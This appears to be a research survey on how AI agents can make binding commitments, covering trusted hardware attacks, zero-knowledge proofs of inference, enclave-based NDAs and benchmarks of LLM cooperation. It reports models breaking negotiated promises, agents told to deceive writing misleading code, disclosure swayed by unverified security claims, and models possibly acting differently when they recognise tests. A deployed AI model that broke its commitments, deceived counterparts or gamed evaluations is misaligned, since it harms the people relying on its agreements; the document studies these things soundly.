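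Chipmakers design server TEEs for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, but many blockchain projects use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in systems already handling money. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum, uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting the transactions they receive. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could steal BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also obtained the master key shared by the machines of Secret, a network for private smart contracts, by reading a related key from a single enclave, without forging any attestation report.

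Attestation proves what code runs but not where, so several projects now try to prove the location as well. Sakurai's system uses the identifier built into each processor. A cloud company signs the identifiers of the machines in its data centres, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report is one of them. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. A key stolen from a machine at home wouldn't help an attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a processor whose identifier the cloud company hasn't signed.

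*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a similar signed statement of who owns an Intel machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Sakurai notes that adding an entry requires a majority vote and costly checks, such as members inspecting the machine in person.

If the weather buyer rents a machine from a cloud company that offers such a proof, the buyer can't reach the memory slots and doesn't control the host, so it would need the company's help to cheat. The seller no longer has to trust the buyer, but it must trust the cloud company to guard its buildings and stay out of the deal. Sakurai's design explicitly doesn't cover attackers who can get at the company's machines, so it offers little protection when the party making the promise also owns the data centre.

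## Can an agent prove things about its policy without revealing its secrets?

Programs can cooperate by reading each other, but an agent's code and prompt often contain secrets. Suppose the forecasting firm tells its buying agent to pay up to 5 for the weather data. A seller that reads this instruction learns that the agent is willing to pay, but also that the seller could charge 4.99 instead of 3. The firm may also have spent heavily on its prompt or on the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine the model's behaviour), and anyone who can read these can copy them.

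### Disclosing a secret on condition that nobody exploits it

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its own army is strong or weak, but Country 1 doesn't.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they go to war. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so fighting is worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which both types accept, and keep 0.4. If it offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak but has to fight when Country 2 is strong, and fighting leaves it with 0.2 on average. The low offer is better if the chance that Country 2 is weak is above one third. A strong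 Country 2 then goes to war, even though both sides would have preferred a split that gave 0.7 to Country 2 and 0.3 to Country 1.

Often the ability to prove one's strength is enough to prevent this. The strongest have a reason to prove it, then the next strongest do, and eventually everyone takes silence as a sign of weakness, which economists call unraveling. But in this example, inspectors who measured Country 2's army would also discover its weak point, and Country 1 could attack it. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess between two locations, and it wouldn't take the risk because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, because proving its strength would only raise the offer to 0.6, which is no better for it than war, and the attack would leave it worse off.

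Di Giovanni and Clifton let each player make its disclosure depend on the other players' commitments:

1. The players have in mind a plan that specifies what everyone does for each combination of secrets.
2. Each player submits a commitment device, such as a program, that can read the other devices.
3. If every device follows the plan, the players disclose their secrets to each other and carry it out.
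4. If one player submits a different device, the others share their secrets among themselves but not with that player, and then act to keep its payoff as low as they can.

Country 2 can now allow the inspection on condition that Country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 to a strong army and not to attack.

Their main theorem is that such a plan is an equilibrium if it gives each player, whatever its secret, at least what it could expect under this punishment. No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The outcomes that the players can reach always include efficient ones. This isn't guaranteed if players can only make unconditional disclosures, or if they can make conditional commitments but can't prove their secrets. In the second case, the plan must give nobody a reason to lie, and in the example, a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.7 instead of 0.2.

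The theorem therefore assumes that a player can withhold a secret but can't fake one. It also assumes that the devices control what the players do, that all players start with the same estimate of how likely each secret is, and that they share a source of random numbers they all trust. Di Giovanni and Clifton call this an idealised standard that current AI systems don't meet.

The requirement that agents can't fake what they disclose is especially hard to meet in trade. Inspectors can count tanks, but the buying agent can't prove that the data are worth no more than 3 to its firm, because the firm could have written a false limit into the prompt. Conditional disclosure works better for secrets that exist as files, code or account balances.

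Di Giovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that doesn't require everyone to use identical devices. It extends Oesterheld's program, which cooperates with a small probability *e* and otherwise simulates its opponent. The new version also checks whether the other players disclose their secrets. Its copies use a shared random signal to stop simulating at the same moment, so the program finishes even in large groups. A player that deviates gains at most (1 − *e*)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it if *e* is 0.01. But the program occasionally reveals its secret to a player that then betrays it.

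Reading another agent's program may expose that agent's secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or putting copies of the agents in a secure box where they can read each other's full code. If a copy tried to send out something that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete everything inside it.

### Publishing a hash

The simplest way to commit to a model or prompt without revealing it is to publish its hash. If a dispute arises, the firm can show the file to an auditor, who checks it against the hash. As in the sealed coin toss, a short prompt needs a long random string added before hashing, so that the seller can't guess the prompt and confirm the guess against the hash.

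A hash doesn't show which model is answering. The firm could publish the hash of a careful model and then use a cheaper one.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap. It shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a provider can prove that the committed model produced a given reply while keeping the weights secret. In outline, it works like this:

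1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash.
2. It runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary chips round fractions differently depending on the order of the additions, so two honest runs can give different replies.
3. It commits to the intermediate results of the run.
4. A random test checks whether those results fit together. The provider derives the random numbers from a hash of what it has already committed to, so it can't prepare for the test.
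5. The provider masks the values it reveals, so that they disclose nothing about the weights.

Step 4 saves the verifier from repeating the whole calculation. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third, C. The direct calculation takes about a billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and check whether C*r* equals A(B*r*), which takes about 3 million. If C is wrong and the random numbers come from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Real systems use more elaborate tests that also work when the verifier doesn't have the tables.

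Until recently, these proofs were too slow to use with large models. In February, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reported taking 14 seconds on a laptop to prove a run of a language model with only 250,000 parameters. In May, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reported 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 8 billion parameters. It concluded that agents would have to rely on trusted hardware, or on schemes that accept a result unless someone challenges it.

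By November, two much faster systems had appeared. FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic, proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove a reply to a prompt of several thousand tokens. The table compares both with zkLLM, an earlier system tested in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware and text lengths differ, so the comparison is rough.

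| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which helps explain FlashProve's speed. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, based on their developers' own figures.

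Proving a reply still takes far more computing time than producing it. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much as Solberg's own software. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which would be reasonable for a $3 sale but not for one worth a few cents.

Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. They reveal some intermediate values, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. This doesn't matter for a model whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives up more for speed. Its method reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. Proving and checking take milliseconds, but the result gives weaker assurance than a proof of the whole run.

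### What the proof covers

The proof applies to the whole-number version of the model, so the provider has to use that version for its replies. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every token, so an honest provider using ordinary software could fail a strict check. The whole-number version also loses some accuracy. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models lost up to 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

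By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's first choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve can't detect when someone has cut a reply short, while Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should.

FlashProve hides the weights, but anyone who checks a proof needs the text that the model received. If the buying agent's limit of 5 is in its prompt, the seller will see it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to hide prompts and private reasoning too. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds, and Song hasn't yet completed the argument that this version reveals nothing.

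Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish single facts. The weather seller could prove that its file contains a reading for every hour of the year without showing the readings. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this may not be enough to sell an idea. First, the buyer has to know what to ask. Someone who wants a forklift might accept proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and then receive an elephant. Second, proving even a single fact may give away something valuable. During the Second World War, proof that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without the method.

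### An enclave that forgets if there is no deal

Ideas are as hard to sell as the weather data, because a buyer won't pay before seeing them and has no reason to pay afterwards. Economists call this the disclosure paradox, and Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of it. Stephenson and colleagues cite a study of 1,600 start-ups in which many investments never happened, possibly because the founders feared investors would copy their inventions. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps only if the inventor can detect a breach and prove it in court.

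Their proposal, an NDAI agreement, puts an agent for each side in the same trusted execution environment:

1. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent inside the enclave, and they negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the buyer receives the invention and the seller receives the money.
4. If either walks away or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

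Suppose an invention would be worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 if the seller developed it alone. Without the enclave, the buyer could take whatever the seller showed it, so the seller shows nothing and gets 40, while the buyer gets nothing. Inside the enclave, the two agents can split the extra 60 equally, so the seller gets 70 and the buyer gets 30. In general, if the seller could get a share *a* of the value alone, an equal split of the rest gives it (1 + *a*)/2 of the value in total.

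The seller now does best by disclosing everything. If it disclosed only half of the invention, it would get 35 for that half and 20 from developing the rest alone, a total of 55 instead of 70. The seller loses nothing by disclosing if the negotiation fails, because the enclave deletes what it received. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the agents serve their principals perfectly and the enclave is secure enough given the secret's value.

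Agents' mistakes reduce the gains but don't necessarily eliminate them. The budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and the seller's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one calculation without a budget limit, the buyer's expected gain disappeared when errors reached 0.4 on the model's scale, compared with 0.6 when there was a limit.

### How valuable a secret the enclave can protect

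To make theft harder, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several enclaves from different providers, so that at least *k* of them must collude to read it. Suppose each thief is caught with probability *p*, one detection exposes them all, and each exposed provider then pays a penalty *C*. If the secret is worth *v*, an undetected theft gives each provider *v*/*k*. Theft doesn't pay if *v* is at most

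*k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This is their final formula, although one step in their derivation uses a different expression for the chance of detection. If *p* is one half, a single enclave protects secrets worth up to *C*, and three protect secrets worth up to 21*C*. If *p* is only 0.01, even three enclaves protect only secrets worth less than a tenth of *C*. The lower value of *p* may be more realistic when a machine's owner can attack its memory in private, as in the hardware attacks of 2025. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding proof that the machine is in a guarded data centre.

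The protection also ends once the deal goes through. The buyer then has the invention and could pass it on, so the seller may still need an ordinary contract.

### A language model as the go-between

The enclave could run one language model as a mediator instead of two negotiating agents. Each side sends the mediator an encrypted statement of what it would accept, and the mediator outputs either the terms of a deal or a notice that no deal is possible. Secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result without any of them having access to all the inputs, could do this if the decision follows a fixed rule, such as comparing two prices. A language model could also handle conditions written in ordinary language and suggest compromises.

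The enclave would stop the mediator from passing one side's limit to the other, and attestation would show which instructions the mediator received. But the parties would still have a reason to lie about their limits. Suppose the mediator proposes the price halfway between the two reported limits. If the seller reports its true minimum of 1 and the buyer its true maximum of 5, the price is 3. The buyer could report 3 instead and pay only 2. But if the buyer reports 2 and the seller reports 3, they miss a deal that would have benefited both. Di Giovanni and Clifton cite a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that private information can make fully efficient bargaining impossible.

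The model may also favour whichever side writes more persuasively. The losing side would find this hard to prove, because deleting the record of the negotiation removes the evidence.

### Do language models trust the enclave?

The theory assumes that the seller's agent knows its secret is safe. But a language model's only evidence of where it is running is its context, because it runs the same way inside an enclave as on an ordinary server. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to different evidence about where they are running.

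Each model acted as an inventor's agent and answered questions about the invention from an investor's agent. Bottazzi and Park used ten inventions and four scenarios and ran every combination five times, for 2,000 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Evidence given to the inventor's agent | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it isn't in a TEE | 0.303 |
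| A statement that it is in a TEE | 0.445 |
| The same statement and a passing attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.091 |

The attestation was simulated. No agent ran in a TEE, and the tool for checking attestation returned a result the researchers had chosen.

An unsupported claim alone raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest investor might learn more just by saying that the conversation is secure. The passing attestation added only 0.023 on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.569 to 0.163 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o also revealed much less after the check passed, and GPT-5.2 barely changed. All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed than when they had only the claim.

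Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models respond reliably to signs of danger but not to evidence of safety. However, they measured trust only through disclosure, and a model may have other reasons not to disclose. Some caution also seems sensible given the known attacks on TEEs. In a real system, the inventor could have ordinary code check the attestation and release the secret to the agent only if the check passes, which would avoid relying on the model's judgement.

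Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried the idea in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They compared ordinary negotiation between language models with negotiation in which failed talks would stay secret. With secrecy, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly, although the researchers had expected more alliances. They suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection they had. They describe the comparison only briefly, and it doesn't rule out other explanations.

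### Knowing the model without knowing what it will do

A proof of inference can show that a particular model wrote "I accept your offer", but not whether that model will send the weather data tomorrow, when it receives different text. Proving that it will would have to cover every input the model might receive, and a proof of inference covers only the inputs in one run.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to combine zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with secret weights achieved a claimed score on a set of tests. An agent could use this method to prove that it kept its promises in 95 of 100 trial negotiations. But it might behave differently in a real negotiation if it can recognise the trials, and a partner without the weights can't run its own trials in private.

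## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can bind themselves?

A commitment device only helps agents that can propose sensible terms, recognise a good offer and act on the deal. To test whether AI agents can do this, researchers have had them play simple games with and without binding agreements.

In these experiments, the software that runs the game also enforces the agreements, almost without error. When two agents sign a contract, the software transfers the points or tokens automatically. Nobody can bribe a judge, withdraw a deposit early or steal a key from a chip. The experiments therefore test how agents use commitments, but not whether escrow, smart contracts or trusted hardware would enforce them in practice.

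### The first trials

In a 2024 journal article, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues studied binding contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, describe the contracts in this line of work as simple, because the agents bargained only over a number in a fixed agreement. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, write that some of these contracts can rule out inefficient equilibria altogether, but may divide the gains very unequally.

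Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues had already extended the idea to the video game Minecraft in a 2023 workshop paper, *Mitigating generative agent social dilemmas*. Their contracts still worked only by adjusting the players' rewards. Yan, Jiang and colleagues followed in 2024 with another workshop paper, *Get it cooperating*. Tewolde and colleagues count both papers as early trials of contracts with language-model agents.

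### Contracts, mediators and reputation compared

CoopEval compares several ways to support cooperation, using the same models and games for each. It has four main games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the pooled research example.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally. A contributor gets back only half a point, but the group as a whole gains.
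- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In all four games, players who consider only their own payoff end up with less than they could get by cooperating. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players meet again, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. With reputation, each player meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's recent games. With mediation, players can authorise a mediator to act for them, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work. With contracts, players pay each other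 according to the actions they take.

The models design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposes one, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. A contract takes effect only if every player then signs it. This avoids the problem Jackson and Wilkie found with promised payments, where one player could profit by changing its own offer.

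Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played each other in different combinations, three times each, and made over 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the published payoffs, rescaled in the same way.

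| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partners only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
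| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts had the highest average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. The two were nearly equal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and simple repetition did better than either in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three runs per combination are too few to say much about any particular pair of models.

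The researchers prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation among rational players. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models used each mechanism. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them, so offering a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

Reputation did worst because the models gave each other little reason to build a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Adding the records of earlier partners slightly reduced cooperation, although it should help an agent tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. When the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%, payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler record rose from 1.32 to 1.54. In theory they should have fallen, since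 a good reputation is worth less when the game may end sooner.

### Can the models write good contracts?

A contract in CoopEval sets one payment for each action. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives *c* from the other player for cooperating and pays the other player *d* for defecting.

If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. A player that defects against a cooperator pays it a reward of *c* plus a penalty of *d*, and so gets 3 − *c* − *d*. Against a defector, a player gets *c* + *d* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if *c* + *d* is above 1, so the players don't need to choose *c* and *d* precisely.

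Under 81% of the contracts proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% of those proposed for the public goods game, cooperating was never worse than defecting, whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles. In that game, 83% of Claude's contracts made cooperation stable, compared with 50% to 67% of the other models' contracts.

A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. All the players then signed the winning contract even more often. Mediators were less successful at this last step, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often chose their own moves even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that using the mediator was the best choice, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

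This may explain why mediation did relatively badly in the public goods game. A cautious mediator cooperates only if all three players authorise it, so one player that stays out can return the whole group to defection.

The average for contracts also hides large differences between models. The version of Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, which is possible because contracts transfer points between players. GPT-4o earned only 0.45 and Claude 0.56, although Claude's figure varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when other players defected. An agent can therefore lose money for its principal under a contract that benefits the group.

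### What happens when better models spread

People may switch to whichever models earn the most for them. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. The six models start with equal shares of a population. At each step, the shares of models that earn more than average against the current population grow, and the other shares shrink.

To see how this can favour cooperation, suppose that half of a population always authorises a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the other half always plays for itself and defects. The mediator cooperates if both players authorise it and defects otherwise. Players who use the mediator get 2 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet a defector, or 1.5 on average. Defectors get 1 against everyone. Under the updating rule in CoopEval, the mediator's users grow from 50% to about 51% of the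 population in one step. As their share grows, they meet each other more often and their advantage increases. After 1,000 steps, almost everyone uses the mediator and the average payoff is close to 2.

Without the mediator, selection favors defectors. If half the population always cooperates, cooperators get 1 on average and defectors get 2. The cooperators die out, and everyone ends up with 1.

The results for measured payoffs were similar. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average payoff after 1,000 steps was 0.99 with repetition and 1.00 with mediation or contracts. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Tewolde and colleagues give no figure for reputation because partners change every round and the team couldn't sensibly build the comparison between models that the figure requires.

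The rise to 1 comes entirely from changes in the models' shares of the population, as each model keeps its original behaviour. GPT-4o would earn 0.25 under mediation against the final population, so its users would gain only by replacing it. The calculation covers just these six models, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the mechanisms would work against agents trained or equipped specifically for these games.

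### Agents that bargain in words

CoopEval's contracts contain only a few numbers, and each game ends after a single choice. Wyse and colleagues' benchmark, CT-Bench, is closer to a business deal because the agents negotiate in ordinary language and then carry out the agreement over several turns.

Two players, red and blue, cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. The red player has 14 red chips and the blue player has 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips for the start and finish. A player that finishes scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't finish scores nothing.

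There are 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help.

In the main version, the players promise to pay for some of each other's moves later in the game. Either player can then refuse to pay, which creates a hold-up problem. For example, if both squares next to the finish are red, the blue player needs help at the end, when the red player may no longer need anything in return.

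Without contracts, the models broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen3-30B broke 94%. The models had agreed to these promises themselves, whereas the announcements in the first experiment by Shi, Zhang and colleagues were assigned.

Wyse and colleagues tried three kinds of contract, which the players negotiate before they start moving:

- A coded contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of the promised chips immediately scores zero.
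- A natural-language contract consists of the negotiation itself. A language model, Qwen3-235B, reads the conversation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the next move.
- A points contract promises the other player up to 20 points if the player making the promise finishes.

All games in the main comparison paired a model with a copy of itself. On the boards where each player needs the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract. Across all 80 boards, the points contract made almost no difference. Both players finished in 62% of games with it and 60% without a contract.

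Wyse and colleagues also tested a version where players swap chips immediately, so nobody has to trust a promise about a later move. Across all boards, both players finished in 65% of these games without coded contracts and 71% with them, compared with 60% and 79% in the main version. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making promises reliable, although players could also use the negotiation to plan their routes.

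### Why natural-language contracts did worse

Both forms of trading contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so under the average contract the players still had to arrange the rest during the game.

The players proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 when contracts were coded, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted when contracts were in natural language. When a model declined to trade, it gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% with coded ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement and didn't notice that they still needed help.

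This fits the trading figures, but a model's stated reasons may not have determined its choice. The coded contract was also a short list of squares that the models could refer back to, which may have made missing squares easier to spot. An experiment that gave the players a clear written summary and still used a judge to enforce the agreement could separate the effect of the wording from that of the list.

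The judge's mistakes seem a less likely cause. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves the judge approved. That check doesn't cover moves the judge wrongly refused, which could leave a player stranded. But in the version with immediate swaps, the contracts paid for almost the same number of moves in both forms, so wrongful refusals were probably uncommon.

Most of the models played each board only once under each type of contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and its result for natural-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points between the first run and the full set. Its results still put the contract types in the same order, but small differences between the other models may be due to chance. The evidence for coded contracts is more consistent. Of the 60 boards where at least one player needs help, coded contracts gave the best or joint-best rate of both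 players finishing on 45, compared with 6 for no contract.

### Who gains when one side needs the deal more

On the unequal boards, both players could still profit from a contract. Suppose the red player can earn 70 points alone, and the blue player needs one red chip to follow an equally short route. The blue player promises the red player 10 points if it finishes, and the red player uses a chip for one of the blue player's moves. The red player loses 5 points for the chip and gains 10, so it ends up with 75. The blue player gets 65 instead of nothing.

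The models rarely found such deals. Across the 40 boards in the main version without contracts, no model left both players better off than they would have been alone. With contracts, the models did so on 6% to 10% of boards, depending on the type of contract.

Coded contracts most helped the weaker player, blue, whose average score rose by 68%, while the red player's didn't change significantly. In 49% of cases, the contract assigned the same number of squares to each side even though only one side needed help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the red player struggled to profit because it would have had to work out the terms and a new route at the same time.

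Points were easier to bargain over, and the stronger player used its advantage more often. In 39% of points contracts on unequal boards, only one player was due to receive anything. Red players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured an average of 7.4 more points than they promised to give. When players could swap chips immediately, both Llama models combined points contracts with mutually beneficial trades on over 40% of these boards.

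In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Wyse and colleagues hid each player's position, chips and best route from the other. The red player's net gain from points contracts fell from 12.9 to 5.1, because it could no longer see how much the blue player needed the red player.

### When an honest agent meets an unreliable one

A company can't choose which agent will be on the other side, so testing a model only against its own copy leaves out an important case. Wyse and colleagues therefore ran 320 games that paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 or Qwen3-30B, on boards where each player needs the other. An even exchange along the shortest routes would give each player a score of 70. The table shows average scores, with the player that moves first listed first.

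| Players | No contract | Coded contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |

When Qwen3-30B moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, then stopped helping once it reached the finish. It kept 6 of its 102 promises in those games. When it moved second, it rejected most of the arrangements that both players needed, so neither scored much. The coded contract raised both players' scores, whichever moved first.

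Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and a coded contract lowered the pair's combined score by 10 to 14 points. GPT-4.1 accounted for most of the drop. It had been breaking about a quarter of its promises to Haiku, which may explain why it scored higher without a contract. The models may also have arranged to help each other less once they had signed a contract, as they did with natural-language contracts.

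Each row covers only 20 boards per type of contract, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Even so, the results suggest that an agent should consider its partner's record before insisting on a contract. GPT-4.1 gained about 45 to 54 points from a binding agreement when its partner was unreliable, but lost about 10 when its partner was honest.

### Programs that read each other

An agent can bind itself by signing a contract, or by handing over its decisions to a program that the other side can read, as in the theory of program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can read and write such programs.

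The reading test used 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and the names of the strategies. When they also replaced the other names in the code with random strings, o4-mini was still right 84% of the time, so it was mostly following the program's logic. Strategies that make random choices were harder to predict.

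An agent that trusted these predictions would still misjudge roughly one program in seven. The test also covers only one partner, a harmless one that always cooperates. A program might cooperate with that partner and still contain a trap for a particular opponent.

For the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. Taking any coin earns a point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Each pair of agents played ten matches. Before each match, each agent could study the other's previous program and write a new one. The new programs could also read each other's code during the match.

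Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score and others to do so as cooperatively as possible. They allowed a third group to mislead opponents, including through the appearance of their own code. GPT-4o then classified what the programs were doing.

The agents with deceptive instructions tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the other side's previous program. They were also the only ones that often wrote code that seemed mainly meant to mislead. But this didn't earn them much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly added defences against exploitation, and their losses to the other types were moderate. Every type earned most when its partner was cooperative.

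The programs made little use of their ability to read each other's code. They examined it most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which works without reading any code. Much of their cooperation may therefore have come from playing repeatedly. The main experiments had no comparison in which the code was hidden, so they can't show how much open code contributed to cooperation.

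Each program also bound its author for only one match of ten rounds, after which the author could replace it. Within each match, the experiment's software guaranteed that the displayed program was the one that ran. Outside an experiment, that guarantee would require something like an attested enclave.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to see which instructions would spread. In the Coin Game, agents told only to maximise their score took over from every starting mix. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. They suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while a fair strategy for the Coin Game also has to handle movement and timing.

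## Which of these tools do AI agents use today?

By late 2026, agents that shop or trade could use several new standards. AP2 proves that a user authorised a purchase. x402 and the card networks' agent services move the money. ERC-8004 records who an agent is and how others rate it. ERC-8183, the only one that provides escrow, holds the money until someone accepts the work.

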